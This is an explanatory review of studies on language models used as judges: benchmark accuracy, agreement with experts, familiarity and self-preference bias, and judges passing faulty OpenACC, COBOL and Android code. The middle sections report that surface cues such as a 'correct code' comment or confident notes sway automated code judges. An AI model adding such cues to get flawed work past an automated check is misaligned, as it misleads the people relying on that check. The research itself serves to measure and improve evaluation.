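
*JudgeBench* measures how often a judge picks the correct answer from a pair. Each of its 350 pairs has one correct and one wrong answer to a question from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, so they differ little in style. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. GPT-4o, with the Arena-Hard prompt, was right on 56.57% of the pairs. The best judge in the original tests, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, was right on 80.86%.

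The researchers also asked four models to answer the underlying questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, followed by the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.70 / 50.65 | 58.93 / 75.00 | 73.81 / 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.04 / 62.34 | 60.71 / 66.07 | 88.10 / 64.29 |
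| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.05 / 55.84 | 63.27 / 69.64 | 66.67 / 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.12 / 49.35 | 37.50 / 64.29 | 64.29 / 26.19 |

All four models were better at judging than at answering in mathematics but worse in coding, by 14 to 38 percentage points, although there were only 42 coding pairs. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o and Claude recognised the correct answer beside a wrong one less than two points more often than they produced it themselves, even though a judge that picks one answer at random and sticks to it would be right half the time.

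Newer judges score far higher. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6% and GPT-5.4 81.2%. The main test showed each pair only once, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o scored 66.7% under the new method, ten points more than in the original tests, so the change of method may explain part of the rise but not most of it.

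The same study shows that a judge's agreement with human preferences reveals little about its ability to tell right from wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. The gap in kappa between the best and worst judges was 0.14 on MT-Bench and 0.60 on JudgeBench.

Near-perfect scores on JudgeBench do not show how judges handle a rare platform, because the benchmark's coding problems come from programming contests, where a model can work out the answer from the problem statement. The finance experiment would be a better test, but nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models. Krumdick and colleagues revised their paper in April 2026 but kept the 2024 models, because each new model would have required another round of expert labels.

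Strong recent models still miss errors in other tests. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) ran newer judges on the olympiad solutions from *Hard2Verify*, and Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the faulty steps. GPT-5.4 was clearly the best judge there, although Opus beat it by 14 points on JudgeBench.

Even a judge that can answer a question may grade it badly. In *RankJudge* (2026), a test of judges on longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked well below Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. *RankJudge* concludes that a model that answers well does not necessarily judge well. The ranking of judges also stayed broadly the same across domains, which suggests that part of the skill of judging does not depend on knowing the subject.

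### Judges compared with subject experts

Comparisons with professionals show what a model judge misses in a specialised field. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 25 questions from its own field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

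GPT-4 agreed with experts on which answer was better in 64% of cases in dietetics and 60% in mental health. The experts agreed with one another in 75% and 72% of cases, respectively. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, a difference of one verdict on 25 questions.

The experts' reasons are more informative than these small differences. One dietitian rejected an answer because it made misleading claims about carbohydrates, and another because it didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems. Its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers and praise them as comprehensive, while the experts often preferred a shorter answer that a patient could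 follow.

Lack of knowledge does not explain all of this. A model may be able to describe the risks of a ketogenic diet and still give them too little weight when prompted to choose the better answer overall. On the narrower question of which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists in 80% of cases but with the dietitians in only 56%.

A legal examination in Poland produced a much larger gap. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in a fictional case. The official examiners marked the three judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass, and GPT-4o marked them against criteria taken from the examiners' documents.

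| Script by | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners on legal provisions, of 30 | GPT-4o on legal provisions, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The examiners complained that the scripts cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and that the reasoning contradicted itself. They found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem that was not in the case. They also admitted that the scripts had looked convincing at first glance. GPT-4o and the examiners disagreed almost entirely about substance. On style and language, GPT-4o's marks were within a point of the examiners' for the two stronger models.

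An invented article of a statute is the legal equivalent of an invented API call. But ignorance alone doesn't explain the failure here, since GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in its prompt. Either it failed to compare the scripts with that analysis, or it treated a plausible citation as good enough. The study documents a severe failure, but it covers only three scripts and one judge from 2024, too few to show how common such failures are.

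Recent judges have agreed more closely with experts when told what to look for. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, the best judge, prompted with a reference, reached a kappa of 0.746 with human raters. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), where judges check answers against rubric items, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.726 with legal experts and GPT-5.4 reached 0.715. Removing four questions on which nearly all the verdicts were the same lowered GPT-5.4's kappa only to 0.705, so the agreement did not come from easy questions. There was no sign that judges favoured models from their own company.

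A rubric supplies much of the knowledge that a judge might lack, so these results are weak evidence of how well a judge grades using only its own knowledge. Most of the remaining errors were false rejections. GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false rejections for every false acceptance, and the Claude and Gemini judges made more than three.

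## How familiar wording sways a judge that lacks knowledge

A judge must return a verdict even when it cannot tell which of two answers is right. Such a judge errs more often, as the finance experiment showed, but the higher error rate could come from either guessing or going by the wording.

### A model for illustration

The following formula is an illustration and does not come from data. A judge compares a wrong answer with a correct one:

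log-odds of picking the wrong answer = a × S − b × K

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a wrong pick divided by the chance of a right one, so zero means the two are equally likely. S is the style advantage of the wrong answer, which is negative when the correct answer is more polished. K is the knowledge advantage of the correct answer, or how clearly the facts favour it. The weight a measures how strongly the judge responds to polish, and the weight b measures how well it can recognise the relevant facts.

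The table gives the chance of a wrong pick when K is 1 and S is 1, 0 or −1.

| Judge | Wrong answer more polished | Equal polish | Correct answer more polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject (a = 1, b = 3) | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Hardly knows it (a = 1, b = 0.2) | 69% | 45% | 23% |

In the second row, the knowledge term is almost zero. Lack of knowledge alone raises the error rate from 5% to 45%, close to chance, and polish on the wrong answer raises it further, to 69%. The gap between the outer columns widens from 10 to 46 percentage points, even though the style weight is the same in both rows.

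A stronger version of the claim is that a judge relies more on style when it lacks knowledge, so that a rises as b falls. This would also widen the gap in percentage points, so an experimenter would have to compare log-odds to tell the two versions apart. In the table, the outer columns differ by 2 in log-odds in both rows. If a rose, the difference would be larger in the second row.

The weight b can also be negative if the judge mistakes the correct answer for an error. With b = −1, the judge picks the wrong answer 73% of the time even when both answers are equally polished.

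Published models contain similar terms. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the log-odds of a judge's choice as the true quality gap between two answers plus the judge's bias. In this model, every judge perceives the quality gap in full. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) lets judges differ in how closely their scores follow human scores, which corresponds roughly to b. But it estimates a single value for each judge across all subjects, so it cannot show whether the value falls when a subject is unfamiliar.

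### Self-preference and familiar text

Research on familiar wording grew out of attempts to explain self-preference. Judges often rate their own answers above those of other models, even when nothing in the prompt identifies the author. This may be a side effect of a familiarity bias, a general preference for text that has low perplexity for the judge. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it.

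Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation with the human votes from Chatbot Arena and eight judges, most of them small models from 2023. They first measured self-preference:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | humans preferred that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | humans preferred the other)

A judge scores 0 if it agrees with humans equally often whether they preferred its own answer or another model's. GPT-4 agreed with humans in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (0.945), but in only 118 of the 278 cases where they preferred the other model's (0.425). The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight judges.

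A high score does not mean that the judge accepted false answers. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explains that it cannot see the user's surroundings and then gives a list, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gives only a list. Neither answer is wrong, but humans preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's and GPT-4 preferred its own.

The researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and human voters each chose the lower-perplexity answer. Human votes are a necessary baseline because a familiar-sounding answer may also be better. Most of the six judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer, and four did so more strongly than humans. At equal perplexity differences, most judges also treated their own answers much like those of other models, which suggests that they were responding to familiar text, whatever its source.

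The researchers could not obtain perplexity values for GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference, so they did not test whether perplexity, the proposed cause, explained its preference. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to fill the gap, and these models responded to perplexity more than humans did.

The evidence is also correlational. The researchers did not change the wording of any answer, and low-perplexity answers may differ from others in length or layout. Low perplexity does not always produce self-preference, either. Each open model in the eight-judge study assigned lower perplexity to its own answers on average, yet three of them slightly underrated those answers. Using human scores for more than 5,000 answers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a similar split among newer models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

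*Beyond the Surface* provides more direct evidence that wording matters, because it had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. Before the rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B's preference for its own answers exceeded a panel of stronger models' preference for them by 18.7 percentage points. When both answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style, this gap fell to 7.2 points. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The questions were general, and the panel's verdicts are only a rough standard, since they agreed with those of human annotators on 74 of 100 sample pairs.

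### From familiar text to an invented API call

If familiar text sways judges, correct answers about a rare platform could be at a disadvantage. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when text surprises a model, the model has probably seen little like it and may not fully understand the subject. Correct use of a rare API may therefore surprise the judge more than an invented call modelled on a common one.

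The claim that familiar wording sways a judge that lacks knowledge is an inference. The CloudAPIBench results make it plausible, since StarCoder2-15B assigned lower probability to correct calls when the functions were rare, and CodeGemma-7B replaced a real Azure function name with an invented one. But neither result compares a judge's perplexity for two names with its verdict on them.

Studies that measure perplexity over whole answers reveal little about this step, because the surrounding prose dilutes the effect of a single name. If one token has a probability of 0.001 in the correct call and 0.5 in the invented one, the correct version's perplexity is about 1.7 times as high as the invented version's in a line of 12 tokens, but only about 3% higher in an answer of 200 tokens.

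A single strange name could still affect a judge's verdict, because a judge does not choose the answer with the lower average perplexity by calculation. A better test would measure perplexity over the disputed call alone. The pairs in *Delulu* would suit this test well because they differ in one name.

### Where perplexity falls short

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used this narrower measurement to study judges' preference for English. The test used multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. The judge chose between a correct and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct.

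To test whether familiar wording explained this, the researchers put each answer into the judge's own usual phrasing and measured perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. The correlation between the perplexity difference and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. The negative sign means that judges tended to prefer the more familiar answer, but a correlation of that size accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

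For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for multilingual grading, language had an effect even when the perplexity difference was the same. The effect was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. A judge may therefore mark down rarely seen material for reasons that perplexity does not capture. The comparison with rare programming platforms is loose, because translation changes every word while an invented API call may change only one. The rewriting step may also have added noise that weakened the correlation.

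A study of code gives stronger reason to doubt that familiarity is the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models write solutions to programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and then judge the solutions against a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test, so the researchers could find the right verdicts by running the tests. They divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own code by its average rate on code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

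GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of the tests that code failed, but wrongly passed unrelated models' code on only 1.9% of the tests their code failed, a ratio of 20. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, which judged its own code slightly more strictly.

The researchers could measure perplexity for the nine judges with public weights. They sorted the outputs for each judge into four groups, from most to least familiar. If familiarity alone caused self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when all the outputs are about equally familiar. In the most familiar group, it was still 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.61.

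This result is less decisive than it looks because the most familiar group covers a quarter of all outputs, and a judge's own code may still be the most familiar within it. The less familiar groups contain too few of the judges' own outputs to resolve this. On two other benchmarks, for instruction following and medical advice, the ratios in the most familiar group were 0.94 and 1.03, as the familiarity explanation would predict.

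As in the finance experiment, a judge may repeat its own mistake when grading, for instance by misreading the problem in the same way. Pombal and colleagues also compared results on only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failing code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's. Repeating a misreading would produce this result even if the wording of the two programs were equally familiar.

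*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested judges on text that none of them had written. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the resulting sets without knowing which model had chosen them. Each model still had recognisable habits of selection, and a simple classifier identified the selecting model in 50.7% of cases, against 10% by chance.

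Several judges at first seemed to prefer their own selections. GPT-5.5, for example, scored its own sets 0.86 points higher on a seven-point scale. But other judges also rated some of these models' selections highly, so the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. With all ten judges, a preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every set the same scores. When they kept all ten but let the size of the preference vary between judges, they again found no significant self-preference.

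The result is evidence against the idea that judges favour their own choices whatever form these take. It is compatible with familiarity bias, since the preference disappeared when the models' own wording was removed. However, the task was a matter of taste, with no wrong answers, so the result is little evidence of how judges treat false technical claims.

A second experiment in the same study shows that a few words can sway a judge even when the material stays the same. The researchers labelled each set as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, regardless of their true source.

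### Tone, length and a changed fact

Besides familiarity, judges respond to other aspects of fluent writing, including tone, length and completeness, which researchers can alter directly. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) took one model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions and ran a series of tests, each applying a different change to all the answers. They then measured how much the model's score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

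| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The result for compressed answers is the most relevant to the OpenACC example, where the correct answer is one line and the wrong one is three paragraphs. Shortening the model's answers lowered its score almost five times as much as putting a factual error in each.

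However, the changes differed in size. An error affected one claim in an answer that might contain many, while sarcasm affected every sentence. The model that compressed the answers was told to keep all the facts, but it may have dropped useful explanation. A user could reasonably prefer a full answer with one mistake to a very terse one, unless the mistake is in the line of code they need.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately before giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Because the same judge gave all the scores, a general impression of the answer could have shaped them all, so the correlations do not prove that style determined the overall score.

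### Comments and names in code

Code has surface features, such as comments and variable names, that do not affect what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features affect judges' verdicts. They collected 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed all comments and asked judges whether each program was correct. Then they altered the programs' surface features in six ways and asked again.

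Each cell in the table gives the false acceptance rate for Python, then the false rejection rate, both calculated from the accuracies the researchers report.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% / 15.3% | 19.3% / 35.8% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49.0% / 7.8% | 34.7% / 17.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39.2% / 15.4% | 18.7% / 36.8% |
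| Comment implying a beginner | 29.0% / 20.4% | 13.2% / 46.8% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 17.5% / 39.5% | 14.5% / 51.3% |
| Variables renamed to random letters | 44.6% / 12.7% | 31.0% / 27.0% |
| One unused function added | 32.8% / 22.3% | 19.8% / 39.3% |

The comment "correct code" contains no evidence, yet it raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 12 percentage points and Claude's by 15. Both judges also rejected fewer correct programs, so the comment made them more lenient towards correct and incorrect code alike. This can raise accuracy if a judge starts out too strict. Llama-3.1-70B rejected 51% of the correct Python programs without the comment and 16.7% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from about 66% to 71%, even though it accepted far more wrong programs.

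Comments that described the wrong task had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o rejected 39.5% of correct Python programs. The code was unchanged, so GPT-4o apparently gave weight to the description. The fluent OpenACC answer surrounds wrong code with a sound description, so a judge that relies on the description would make the reverse error and accept the code.

The result for variable names is hard to reconcile with familiarity bias. Replacing a name such as `total_sum` with 24 random letters should make a program far more surprising to a language model, so a judge with this bias should reject it more often. GPT-4o and Claude instead accepted more programs, both correct and incorrect. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random names of two or more letters had the same effect, which grew with the length of the name. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge may take long names as a sign of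 sophistication. They did not measure perplexity, so the test does not directly refute familiarity bias, but it shows that unfamiliar text does not always count against an answer.

Extra code could also sway the judge. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's false acceptance rate from 36.5% to about 53% and lowered its false rejection rate from about 20% to 11%. Length and apparent complexity rose together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

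Asking Gemini to come up with test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points. But Gemini did not run the tests, and its accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%.

### Whether anyone varied the judge's knowledge

These experiments show that wording can change a judge's verdict, but they don't test whether the effect is larger where the judge lacks knowledge, which the claim about specialised domains also requires. Wataoka and colleagues used general conversations, and Moon and colleagues used easy problems in widely used programming languages. The average shift in accuracy was almost the same in all five languages, from 7.4 percentage points in C++ to 8.0 in Python, but the study included no rare language.

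In one test, Feuer and colleagues replaced the Arena-Hard questions with questions from non-technical online forums, including one where historians answer the public, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This might mean that judges have much the same preferences across subjects. But the researchers did not check which questions the judge could answer, so the test cannot show what happens when the judge lacks knowledge.

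*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of such cases in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. This may reflect a strong preference for familiar text where the judge lacks knowledge.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They kept the question and the correct answer, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with one from another model. If the judge was drawn to its own text, its preference for the wrong answer should fall sharply after this swap.

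When another model's wrong answer replaced the judge's own, the judge's preference for the wrong answer in most cases fell only a little. On short Python problems it had failed, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 39% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers about 30%. For Qwen2.5-72B on general knowledge questions, the figures were 62% and about 43%. Over 37,448 comparisons from several earlier experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the preference for other models' wrong answers. The judges were also about equally uncertain whichever model had written the wrong answer.

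This is the closest evidence on the knowledge term in the illustrative formula. When a judge has failed a question, it often backs a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, as one would expect if b were small. But the researchers did not vary the style of the answers, so they could not estimate a. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and may guess at random or fall back on "shallow heuristics". The averages fit either description, because a judge that always picked the more polished answer would also be wrong about half the time if polish were unrelated to correctness.

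An experiment to separate guessing from reliance on style would have to vary the wording both on questions the judge can answer and on questions it cannot. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, has part of that design. One condition keeps the code the same and adds a long self-justifying note to one candidate. Another surrounds one candidate with confident comments, such as a claim that it "definitely handles edge cases". The judges include a code-specialised model and a general model of similar size from the same family, so comparing them can show whether training on code changes a judge's sensitivity to such additions. Training on code is still a crude substitute for knowing a particular platform, because a code-specialised judge may have been trained on millions of Python files and hardly any OpenACC.

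## Specialised code that judges pass although it is wrong

In *LLM4VV*, Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024) at the University of Delaware used real OpenACC and OpenMP code to test whether a language model could take over the review of compiler tests. A compiler test is a small program that uses a feature of a system such as OpenACC and checks that it works, for instance by doing the same calculation in serial and in parallel and comparing the results. Experts usually write and check these tests by hand.

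### A judge for compiler tests

The researchers took handwritten tests from the public OpenACC and OpenMP validation suites. They left half of the files unchanged and broke each of the others in one of five ways. The judge was deepseek-coder-33b, an open model that had done best at writing such tests in the group's earlier work. It classified one file at a time as correct or incorrect, using a list of criteria that covered syntax, directives, clauses, memory management, compliance with the specification and the logic of the test. In this first round it had no compiler.

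The table shows how many files of each kind the judge classified correctly.

| Change to the file | OpenACC | OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Memory allocation removed or directive swapped | 31 of 203 (15%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Opening bracket removed | 15 of 125 (12%) | 29 of 39 (74%) |
| Undeclared variable added | 16 of 108 (15%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| Whole file replaced with unrelated code | 94 of 117 (80%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
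| Last bracketed block removed | 14 of 114 (12%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| None (valid file) | 586 of 668 (88%) | 84 of 216 (39%) |

The judge's overall accuracy was 56.63% for OpenACC and 40.60% for OpenMP. The researchers also calculated a bias score, the number of broken files accepted minus the number of valid files rejected, divided by the total number of errors. The score ranges from −1, where every error is a false rejection, to 1, where every error is a false acceptance. It was +0.717 for OpenACC and −0.031 for OpenMP.

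The judge accepted 88% of the valid OpenACC files, but it also accepted 474 of the 550 broken files that contained some OpenACC (86%). It passed nearly everything that looked like OpenACC, so its verdict was almost no help in telling correct code from broken code.

On OpenMP, the judge did worse than chance. It accepted 58% of the broken files but only 39% of the valid ones, and it passed 49 of the 51 files that contained no OpenMP at all. The researchers suspected that their prompt had led the model to rely on general knowledge of code review rather than its knowledge of OpenMP and OpenACC. An unrelated program may be good code, so a general reviewer would have little reason to fail it. But with the same prompt, the judge caught 80% of the unrelated files in the OpenACC test.

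### What compiler and runtime output changed

In a second round, the researchers compiled and ran every file, then added the return codes, error messages and output of both the compiler and the program to the judge's prompt. They tried a direct prompt, which kept the list of criteria, and an indirect prompt, which asked the judge to describe what the program would do and then decide whether that description fitted a valid compiler test.

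They also calculated how a pipeline would have done if it automatically rejected every file that failed to compile or run and used the judge's verdict only for the rest.

The table gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate, both calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Method | OpenACC | OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the code alone | 75% / 12% | 58% / 61% |
| Judge with compiler and runtime output, direct prompt | 34% / 8% | 41% / 7% |
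| Judge with compiler and runtime output, indirect prompt | 30% / 21% | 47% / 4% |
| Pipeline, direct prompt | 18% / 21% | 7% / 8% |

With the direct prompt, accuracy rose to 79.01% for OpenACC and 76.01% for OpenMP. But the two rounds used different files, so the compiler output may not account for the whole rise. The first round included some Fortran for OpenACC and only C for OpenMP. The second used C and C++ for both and left out OpenMP features introduced after version 4.5 because many compilers do not support them fully.

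Even with the extra information, most of the judge's errors were false acceptances. With the direct prompt, it accepted 35 of the 146 OpenACC files that lacked an opening bracket. The pipeline rejected all 146, so each of those 35 must have failed to compile or run, and the judge's prompt included evidence of the failure. Ignorance of OpenACC therefore cannot explain these verdicts. In the Polish legal examination, GPT-4o similarly passed scripts that contradicted the correct analysis it had been given.

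A judge is sometimes right to discount a failure, because validation suites exist to expose faulty compilers and a correct test can fail when the compiler is at fault. The direct judge also accepted 115 valid OpenACC files that had failed to compile or run and that the pipeline wrongly rejected.

The judge hardly improved on OpenACC files that were missing their last bracketed block. It caught 15% of them with the direct prompt and 27% with the indirect one. The pipeline with the direct prompt caught only 38 of 176, so at least 138 of the damaged files compiled and ran without an error. If the missing block was the one that compared the results, the program would finish normally without testing anything. Compiler output would not reveal such a fault, so the judge would have to notice that the block was missing.

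### Rarity and the OpenMP result

The judge, deepseek-coder-33b, was poor at telling valid OpenACC files from broken ones and even worse with OpenMP files, which surprised the researchers. OpenMP is older than OpenACC and probably has more examples in training text, so the model should have done better on it if rarity alone determined how well a model judges. False acceptances were more common for OpenACC, which does fit the rarity explanation. The two sets are hard to compare, however, because they also differed in programming languages and in how common each fault was.

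In a follow-up with better-matched files, *LLM4VV*, Sollenberger, Ali Zada and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on a valid and a broken copy of every test. The results were more conventional. On average, the models were more accurate on OpenMP, and their mistakes on OpenACC leaned further towards accepting broken code. They did worst on Fortran, which the researchers attribute to the abundance of C and C++ in modern training data. The earlier OpenMP result may therefore have come from the one model, its prompt or the choice of files.

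The follow-up also suggests that being good at writing tests does not make a model good at judging. The researchers scored the judges by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts are no better than guessing. DeepSeek-Coder was clearly the best at writing tests, 43.4% of which compiled and ran, but it ranked fifth of six as a judge, with a coefficient of 0.349. The best judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.447. These scores combine results from a pipeline like the one above and a second method, in which the judge retrieved passages from the specifications but had no compiler output. The pipeline did much better than retrieval, although some of its accuracy came from the compiler.

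Neither study tests whether fluent writing misleads a judge. The faults were crude, such as a missing bracket, an undeclared variable or a file about something else. Even the swapped directives in the first study were syntactically incorrect, unlike the plausible `map` clause in the invented OpenACC answer. The researchers did not polish the broken files or add explanations to them, and faults inserted by a script may differ from those that models make. The first study does show that a judge can pass most of the faulty code in a specialised system even when no fluent prose accompanies it.

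### Missing checks in COBOL

A second study, *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), looked at errors closer to those that matter in practice. It examined judges that IBM uses to assess generated COBOL, a business programming language still used in many older systems. The programs work with IMS, IBM's Information Management System. Public COBOL code and test suites are scarce, and many of the conventions are undocumented.

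The researchers had mistral-medium-2505 write 100 COBOL programs with realistic errors, and experts confirmed the errors. Two of the production judges assessed the programs. The experts then noted what the judges had missed and sorted the recurring omissions into six categories.

| Category | Example of an error that judges missed |
|---|---|
| Interface usage | A call to an external routine with missing or mismatched parameters |
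| Error handling | No check that a call succeeded |
| Resource handling | Code that opens or closes a resource which the system should manage automatically |
| State management | Restart logic that uses the wrong control block |
| Access logic | A selector for retrieving data that has the wrong format |
| File input and output | An attempt to write to a file that the program never declared |

Several of these errors are omissions, like the deleted block in the OpenACC tests. The researchers concluded that models are good at recognising what is in a program but struggle to work out what is missing. Judges also missed errors that depend on the order of execution, such as using a file before opening it, and errors whose evidence is spread across distant lines. Some of this is weak reasoning about programs, but to notice a missing status check, a judge must also know that the platform requires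 one.

The researchers turned the experts' findings into a checker, a program that searches COBOL code for more than 30 kinds of error by matching patterns. The checker writes a short message for each error it finds, which the researchers call an analytic hint. They added the hints for each COBOL program to the judge's prompt, either alone or with an instruction to address them in detail.

The test used 100 new programs and four judges, based on Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Without hints, the judges detected about 45% to 63% of the errors. With hints, they detected 48% to 74.1%, depending on the judge and the prompt, and gpt-oss-120b achieved the highest rate. Most of the additional errors they detected were ones the checker had found.

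These percentages depend on an estimated total, because nobody knew exactly how many errors each program contained. The researchers counted every error found by either the checker or the judge without hints. Any error that both missed is left out, which makes the detection rates too high. A false alarm from the judge counts as a real error, which also inflates the judge's rate.

The method also favours the hints. Suppose that a judge and the checker each find five errors in a program, with one in common. Together they find nine different errors, so the judge's detection rate is 56%. If the judge then receives the checker's five findings as hints and repeats them all, but keeps only two of its other four findings, its rate rises to 78%, although it has discovered nothing new and lost two findings.

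In a separate comparison, gpt-oss-120b matched the issues each judge raised with hints against those it raised without them. With hints, the judges repeated only about 45% to 70% of their original issues, and Fandina and colleagues suggest that the hints had narrowed their attention. That is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which detection of the judges' original findings stayed stable or improved slightly. A judge may also raise different issues when run twice with the same prompt, so part of the loss could be ordinary variation.

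Each test program contained several errors, so a judge could miss half of them and still rate the program poorly. The study therefore shows that production judges miss specialised errors, but it gives no false acceptance rate.

### Invented symbols in Android code

The errors in *Hallucination Inspector*, by Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), are the closest to the invented API calls relevant here. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Codestral 22B, each updated 51 pieces of Android code that used an outdated method. The prompt named the new method, so the models mainly had to write the surrounding code, such as the lines that create the objects that method needs.

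One case involved Android's media player, where the old method, `setAudioStreamType`, took a number and the new one, `setAudioAttributes`, takes an object that the programmer assembles with a helper called a builder. The generated code used the builder but called `setStreamType` on it, which the builder does not have, and passed the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist. Real constants have names such as `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`. Both invented names follow Android's naming style, and either would stop the code from compiling.

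The researchers labelled the results by hand and found invented symbols in 26 of Qwen's 51 updates and 21 of Codestral's. They then asked GPT-5-mini to find these symbols. The judge had the old code, the new code, and the signatures of the old and new methods.

GPT-5-mini missed eight cases of invented symbols in each model's code, catching 67% of the cases in Qwen's code and 56% in Codestral's. It also raised eight false alarms on Qwen's code and ten on Codestral's, so half of the Codestral code it flagged had no invented symbols. Leniency alone would not explain these false alarms, but one would expect both kinds of error from a judge that did not know which Android symbols exist.

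The recall figures are approximate, because the reported rates and error counts imply 24 and 18 cases rather than 26 and 21. A detection also counted only if the judge's explanation matched the researchers' notes, so rejecting faulty code for the wrong reason counted as a miss. The judge may therefore accept faulty code less often than the recall figures suggest.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that looks up each symbol in the official Android specification. It caught 73% of the cases in Qwen's code and 90% in Codestral's, with no false alarms. Most of the cases it missed were calls with a real method name but the wrong argument types.

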